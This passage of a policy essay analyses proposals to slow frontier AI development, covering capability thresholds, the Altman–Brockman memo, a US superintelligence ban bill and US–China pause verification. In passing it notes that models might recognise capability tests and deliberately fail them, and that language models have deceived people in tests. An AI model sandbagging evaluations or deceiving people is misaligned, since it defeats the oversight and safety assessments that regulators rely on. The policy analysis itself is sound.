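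Companies would also look for ways around the wait. One way is to improve models in steps too small for any model to count as "much more capable" than the last. Five 10% improvements compound to 61%, so the agency would need to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait. As under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, a company could also pass off capability research as safety work unless embedded evaluators read its research logs.

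The other principles depend heavily on who does the checking. thezvi supports them but can't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. Regulators would also have to judge a model's dangers before anyone had trained it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation is doomed because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A cautious agency could refuse permission whenever the evidence was poor, as drug regulators do. That would put it under great pressure, because each refusal could cost a company billions.

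Amodei suggests that an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, could set the thresholds. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, mainly to understand automated AI research and advise on it. Anthropic earned that much every 11 hours in the third quarter. An agency that had to approve training runs would probably need much more money, and salaries high enough to attract people from the companies it regulated.

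Amodei considered a legal cap on the computing power that companies use to improve AI, but prefers capability thresholds, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A compute cap would be easier to check, since an inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, but it would become less effective each year as researchers found ways to get more from the same chips. Thresholds avoid that problem but rely on tests that a model might recognise and deliberately fail.

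### The Altman and Brockman memo

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo that called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That could protect readable reasoning, since a developer whose models became harder to follow would have to stop at that threshold.

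OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that always gives the right next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

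Models split text into pieces in different ways, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one eighth. If the first treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity on that word is 8. If the second splits it into three pieces and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, though it predicted the word no better. An auditor could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character. A fair comparison would still require all the developers to use the same test text, and none of them to have trained on it.

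Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A developer could make its model much more capable through later training without changing its perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The memo says developers should use other evaluations as well, and the proposal would have to rely mainly on those.

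The memo's biggest gap is enforcement. It proposes that developers agree on common standards but doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Any developer could avoid the limit by not agreeing to it. And if developers did agree on binding limits among themselves, they would face the antitrust risk that a statute avoids.

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed more specific enforcement than the 2026 memo does. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported that they wanted an international body to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and that they mentioned a collective agreement to limit how fast AI capabilities grew. The 2026 memo includes a more concrete measure of capability but does not provide for an inspector.

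OpenAI says it wants a rule that covers everyone because its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and it doesn't know whether other labs follow comparable standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and wants every frontier lab to commit to the same, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This position would mean more if OpenAI had said what evidence would make it give up on building superintelligence.

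### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also halt work on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. The bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example could perform that many operations in a month, so the pause would cover every frontier developer.

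After the pause, a company would need a charter to build advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing language models have deceived people in tests, so regulators who interpret this strictly could ban models that companies already sell.

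The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In their press statement, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed people in most domains. A court could decide that a model matching people at many kinds of office work meets the first definition but not the second.

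The bill's penalties are severe enough to change how executives behave, partly because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets involved, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

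A developer could try to stay under 10²⁵ operations by finding more efficient ways to train, or move its training abroad. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American law can't bind a foreign company outside its jurisdiction. The bill also relies on the president to end the pause. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department half staffed, and one who disliked regulation could staff it quickly and approve weak rules.

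Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. The bill was still in committee in November. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

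Sanders had already tried to limit computing power with a bill in March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The halt would be easy to enforce because data centres are hard to hide, but companies could continue training in the ones they already had. IFP objects that a moratorium would also take away computing power that people could use for safety research and other valuable work.

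### Campaign money, state laws and public opinion

Since 2025, AI companies and investors have put large sums into American elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts, started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The committee supports a single national policy instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law. Brockman, who helped fund the committee, also co-wrote a memo asking for shared safety standards. The memo doesn't ask for federal rules, though he could consistently support those while opposing state ones.

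In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. A legislator who votes for a strict law now has to expect a well-funded opponent, but may also get some support.

The industry's allies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding federal money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 stayed in force.

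Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could be good or bad for safety. Companies complain about following fifty sets of rules, and one strong national law would cover developers everywhere in the country. But if Congress replaced state laws with a weaker one, developers would be less constrained than they are now. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the regulations.

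Large majorities favour regulation in opinion polls. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) cites Sanders as writing that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74% don't trust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that AI could threaten human survival, but it names no pollster. General support for safeguards reveals little about how much people would give up for them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Legislators can still ignore a majority if few people base their vote on the issue, whereas a campaign donor may care about little else.

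The White House prefers what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January. That should help such bills get a hearing, but Trump could still veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

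### Regulatory capture

In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would serve its interests. Economists call this regulatory capture. In its usual form, a large company supports expensive rules because it can afford to follow them and smaller competitors can't.

The laws that Anthropic has supported don't fit that description well. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic and its strongest rivals would therefore bear almost all of the burden. A mandatory wait before using a new model for research would hurt the leader most, because it couldn't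 use its best model for that work while others caught up.

A law requiring embedded evaluators and published risk reports would still benefit Anthropic, which already has both, because xAI or Meta would have to do more to comply. But that isn't necessarily regulatory capture. Making careless companies adopt a careful company's practices also benefits the public if the practices work.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes a more damaging criticism. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted did none of what the essay recommends. That bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, according to Common Dreams. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, UA.News reports.

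The October draft counts against Sacks's theory, because a company hoping to burden its competitors would want a strict law. It supports the suspicion that developers want a weak law to prevent a stronger one. California and New York both dropped their bans on risky releases before passing their laws, which also fits this suspicion better than Sacks's theory. Westover and Sheffield have a similar worry, that companies will "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

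In response to the charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and mostly distrust the industry. The leaked draft partly supports him, because lobbyists had promoted it in private and Anthropic promised changes after it leaked. But the technical details of a capability threshold will get less public attention than a leaked bill, and companies will know far more about them than the regulator.

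Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make enacting his principles one of his top priorities. The new Congress could test both men's predictions by introducing a bill that includes the 60- to 90-day wait and the power to block training, and that does not override state law.

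## An agreement between the United States and China

An American law could slow Anthropic, OpenAI and their domestic rivals, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that restraint at home would give China the lead. Whether they are right depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American developers, and on whether the two governments could check on each other well enough to slow down together.

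### The case against slowing down alone

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing, which they oppose, as resting on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate every other state; a country's security therefore depends on who gets there first; and some rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four hold, a country that pauses risks permanent subordination and gains little safety, because its rival can still cause the catastrophe it fears. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so a slowdown would hold back safety research too.

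*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a less familiar reason for caution by extending Gan's model of competing labs to two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. The common rule with no deadline cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6% when the model had only one country, but with two it would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months.

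In this model, some domestic rules make the world more dangerous. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the leading country from 75% to 65% if we ignore the follower, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. Making researchers use an older AI model, much as Amodei's proposed wait would, lowers the leading country's chance to 68% but raises the worldwide chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI models are most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous time.

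In the same model, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27%. The leader can't safely pause for much longer by itself, because the follower catches up after 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

Those figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If it can't, a lead improves safety much less because the follower's development remains dangerous, and even the joint 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

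### How far behind Chinese developers are

A December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The first estimate draws mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of release dates. A lead of six to seven months would give American companies more room to slow down than the four months by which open models trail closed ones.

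The second estimate starts with compute. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

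ChinaTalk calls the wider practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price. They also learn from published research, gossip and sometimes spies. Distillation happens on a large scale. ChinaTalk describes a September campaign in which Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with an American model to improve its own software engineering.

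If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy. The gap between the best American and Chinese models might therefore stay much the same. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, such a delay wouldn't pace development, because companies could keep building more capable models in private.

Limits on compute would slow development itself, but they might reduce the American lead less than one would expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. If American labs gave up half their compute, their lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to just under 10. The actual lead would be about three months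 if distillation still recovered 6.5 months for the Chinese labs, or nearly five if it recovered half the gap, as it does now. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such restrictions would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for China.

These estimates are uncertain. Evidence on the value of distillation is scarce, and IFP relies on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Release dates also don't account for models that companies use internally before releasing them. To adjust for this, ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the American lead, which is a personal guess. Nobody has observed the 13-month gap, because Chinese developers have always been able to follow American ones.

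Distilling American models may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also do less to slow China. Chinese developers can still get around these defences by buying access through resellers, and by training on the actions a model takes when it writes software, which remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk also thinks China is closest to the United States in coding. Since AI research is mostly software work, the average gap between the two countries may overstate how long American companies could safely wait.

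### Whether restraint could be in each country's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for the likely winner. Racing raises several largely separate risks, including loss of control, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a country that fears losing. Five independent dangers with a 5% chance each, for example, would together give a 23% chance of at least one disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate the others, and point out that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too.

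Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if the other side is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. A supporter of racing could reply that certainty isn't necessary. In the two-player game with payoffs representing Bessent's fears, a one-in-five chance that China would race was enough to make racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that diplomacy and deterrence can lower that chance, but they can do so only if each side can see what the other is doing.

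*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's self-interest. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, and losing control of AI has a payoff of −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1 because a state may have more to lose from a catastrophe than to gain by winning.

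A simplified version shows how this again creates an assurance problem. Two evenly matched states compete for a prize worth 1 that only one can win. If both pause, each still has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure to finish first but faces a 15% risk of a loss of *C* instead of the prize, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state whose rival pauses therefore does better to pause too if *C* is above about 2.3. But if its rival races, a state that pauses gives up the prize and still faces the 15% risk, so it does better to race too.

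The result depends heavily on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. If the chance is only 5%, *C* has to exceed 9 before a state would rather pause. An American official who thinks the danger is small can therefore favour racing without making a logical error.

In the full model, one state can be ahead, and it is uncertain how much capability superintelligence requires. In one outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the follower races to overtake it. Opponents of an American slowdown predict this outcome. States in the model are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and are more willing to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage.

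Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters and polls, one of which found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a prohibition. Dung is also an author, so the paper isn't independent support for his earlier argument.

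### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's paper describes how long a joint pause could last once both countries had agreed to it. A follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through copying, which closes a share δ of the remaining capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops and nothing else changes, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

Suppose copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first, so that δ*G*/*a* is 4. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind then has a δ of about 0.133, and needs about 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

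Compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, which doubles each country's capacity for research every year, even if neither trains a better model. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader. If it waits two years to cheat, it needs less than six months. The gap in capability looks the same on both dates, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the secret programme and respond.

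Gan then works out whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. A cheating country that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than keeping to the pause once *p* reaches 32%.

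When there is less time to respond, inspectors have to search more intensively to have the same 32% chance of catching a cheat. Each country gains only 1.5 from the pause, so it would rather race if monitoring lowered its payoff by more than that.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
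| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries prefer the pause to a race, which is worth 1, until month 18.9. The pause could last until month 25.5 if the follower matched the leader's safety research and inspectors verified this, because the pause would then be safer and so worth more. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8 even without the joint safety research. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after catching the other cheating, the pause would last only until month 10.9. Growth in compute shortens the time to respond, so a treaty that also limited new chips should last longer.

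These dates are a poor basis for planning a treaty, because the payoffs are illustrative and racing remains a stable outcome even when a pause is possible. With a 32% chance of detection, 68% of secret advances succeed, which a government that fears domination might find unacceptable. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but by Gan's figures a leader that waited out a 36-month pause and then restarted would still finish first.

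The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At the 80% used in Gan's main model, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would not restart even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it from cheating. Safety research makes the threat to restart believable after about six months, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

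### What each side could check

To detect a secret programme in time, inspectors could use several methods, each of which would miss something:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the registry began, and what a chip is used for | Chip makers could start with new chips, but nobody has a complete record of old ones |
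| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a declared site holds and how much power it uses | Undeclared sites and, without access to the computers, what they are running | Counting could start soon after both sides agreed to admit inspectors |
| On-chip measurement | How much a chip has computed and perhaps whether it was training a model | Unregistered chips and any that someone has tampered with | Researchers still have to build and test systems that both sides could trust |
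| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false records and forbidden research | Programmes whose staff are loyal, frightened or few | Some legal protection in the United States, but very dangerous in China for anyone exposing a state programme |

A registry is practical because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The US government could build on its export records, and IFP wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold. China would have to supply records of the chips it makes, and the United States would have little means of checking them.

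Inspectors would find a large undeclared site more easily than a small one. About 8,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could carry out 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model. They would draw roughly ten megawatts, no more than many factories. Satellites could photograph the building but not show what was inside. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute that wouldn't need Chinese permission.

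On-chip measurement could show what a chip has been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show its training records to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the fingerprints. This could reveal a forbidden training run without giving inspectors a permanent copy of the model. The method would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

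IFP proposes testbeds, prizes and government research programmes for these technologies, along with a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. The technologies would have to be developed and proven before a treaty could depend on them, so a treaty signed next year would have to start with declarations, counting and human inspectors.

Whistleblowers can expose what no instrument would detect, such as a team that disguises capability research as safety work. But they may come forward too late to help. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been running for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik defected. In Gan's example, there is at most a year to respond.

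Several weak methods together could still deter cheating in that example. If inspectors and whistleblowers each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret advance in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 36%, just above the 32% required. But both governments would have to believe those figures, and they have never tried anything like this with AI.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of inspections. Chatham House described a Chinese objection to sharing model weights. Counting chips would partly avoid that objection, but inspectors could still learn where important facilities are and how to attack them. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so a government worried about exposing its secrets would accept less monitoring than the model implies.

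### What a treaty could say

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provisions go far beyond anything the two governments have accepted:

| Subject | MIRI's draft | Current position of the two governments |
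|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No superintelligence until development can proceed safely | Talks about the risks and benefits of AI |
| Training | Ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²² | No joint limit |
| Chips | Keep any group more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a registered and monitored site | US export controls, but no joint registry |
| Research | Ban work that advances superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | No joint restriction |
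| Inspection | Check how chips are used, investigate suspected breaches and protect whistleblowers | No inspections, but a planned channel for reporting incidents |
| Breaches | Allow protective action against dangerous projects, including those in countries outside the treaty | No agreed penalty |

The treaty would stop companies from training new frontier models, because its training limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model to pose systemic risk. The limit on chips is low because a small number of hidden chips could be enough to reach the training limit. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, but 80 would need only about one year. Better methods would also produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so the draft restricts research as well.

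The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify. A new training method can fit in a short document, and the same idea may help make a model safer or more capable. Negotiators on biological weapons faced much the same problem with equipment that could make either vaccines or weapons. A broad ban could also stop the safety research that gives a pause most of its value in Gan's model.

Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would allow more development. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. They declare their compute, admit inspectors to count chips, train only in audited data centres and make their research transparent. They have six years to develop verification before the pause. But the pause lasts 60 months,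 well beyond any of the dates in Gan's example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new compute or larger gains from cooperation.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its proposed treaty doesn't yet exist. A smaller first agreement could require both countries to declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips in a few of them. It would test how much each side was willing to reveal before either relied on the other's restraint, but it wouldn't slow development.

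### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

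On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

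A useful channel would need reporting rules as well as a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The United States could start from California's reporting rules, but a warning sent within the 15 days they usually allow might be too late to stop an attack.

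Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement restricts how militaries use AI and does not limit how fast companies develop it.

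Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xi's call is compatible with the state newspaper's earlier hostility to Amodei's proposal, since China can favour safety talks and still reject a slowdown that would preserve America's lead. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

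Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event covered by VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. If he is right, a larger American lead might make China either more willing to compromise or less willing to freeze the gap.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about its risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami this December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

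Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. By then, the swarms of agents that Amodei warned about in September could already exist. None of the compact's four aims limits the pace of development, but the compact could still help create shared standards for evaluators. Britain has more capacity for that work than the US government. The American counterpart to Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

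### How export controls affect an agreement

Export controls limit the chips that China can use to train AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the receiving company is headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

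The controls can help an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring such a follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. Limiting copying delays the follower even more than limiting its compute growth. Halving the rate at which it can copy adds 2.9 months to the 12, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3.

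But a stronger leader can make an agreement less attractive to the follower. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half the control over AI whether they race or pause. If the leader's share is 55% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the pause holds only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts less than three months. Export controls could therefore allow more time to detect cheating but also give China more reason to cheat.

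The controls also create friction between the two countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If controls push Chinese companies towards chips made in China, a registry based on American sales will cover less of China's compute.

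American chip controls apply whether China races or holds back, so unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, they don't reward restraint. The United States could offer some chips in return for declarations and inspections, and deliver them only to registered data centres. It would have to keep the quantities small at first, because every shipment would reduce the time it had to respond if China broke the agreement.
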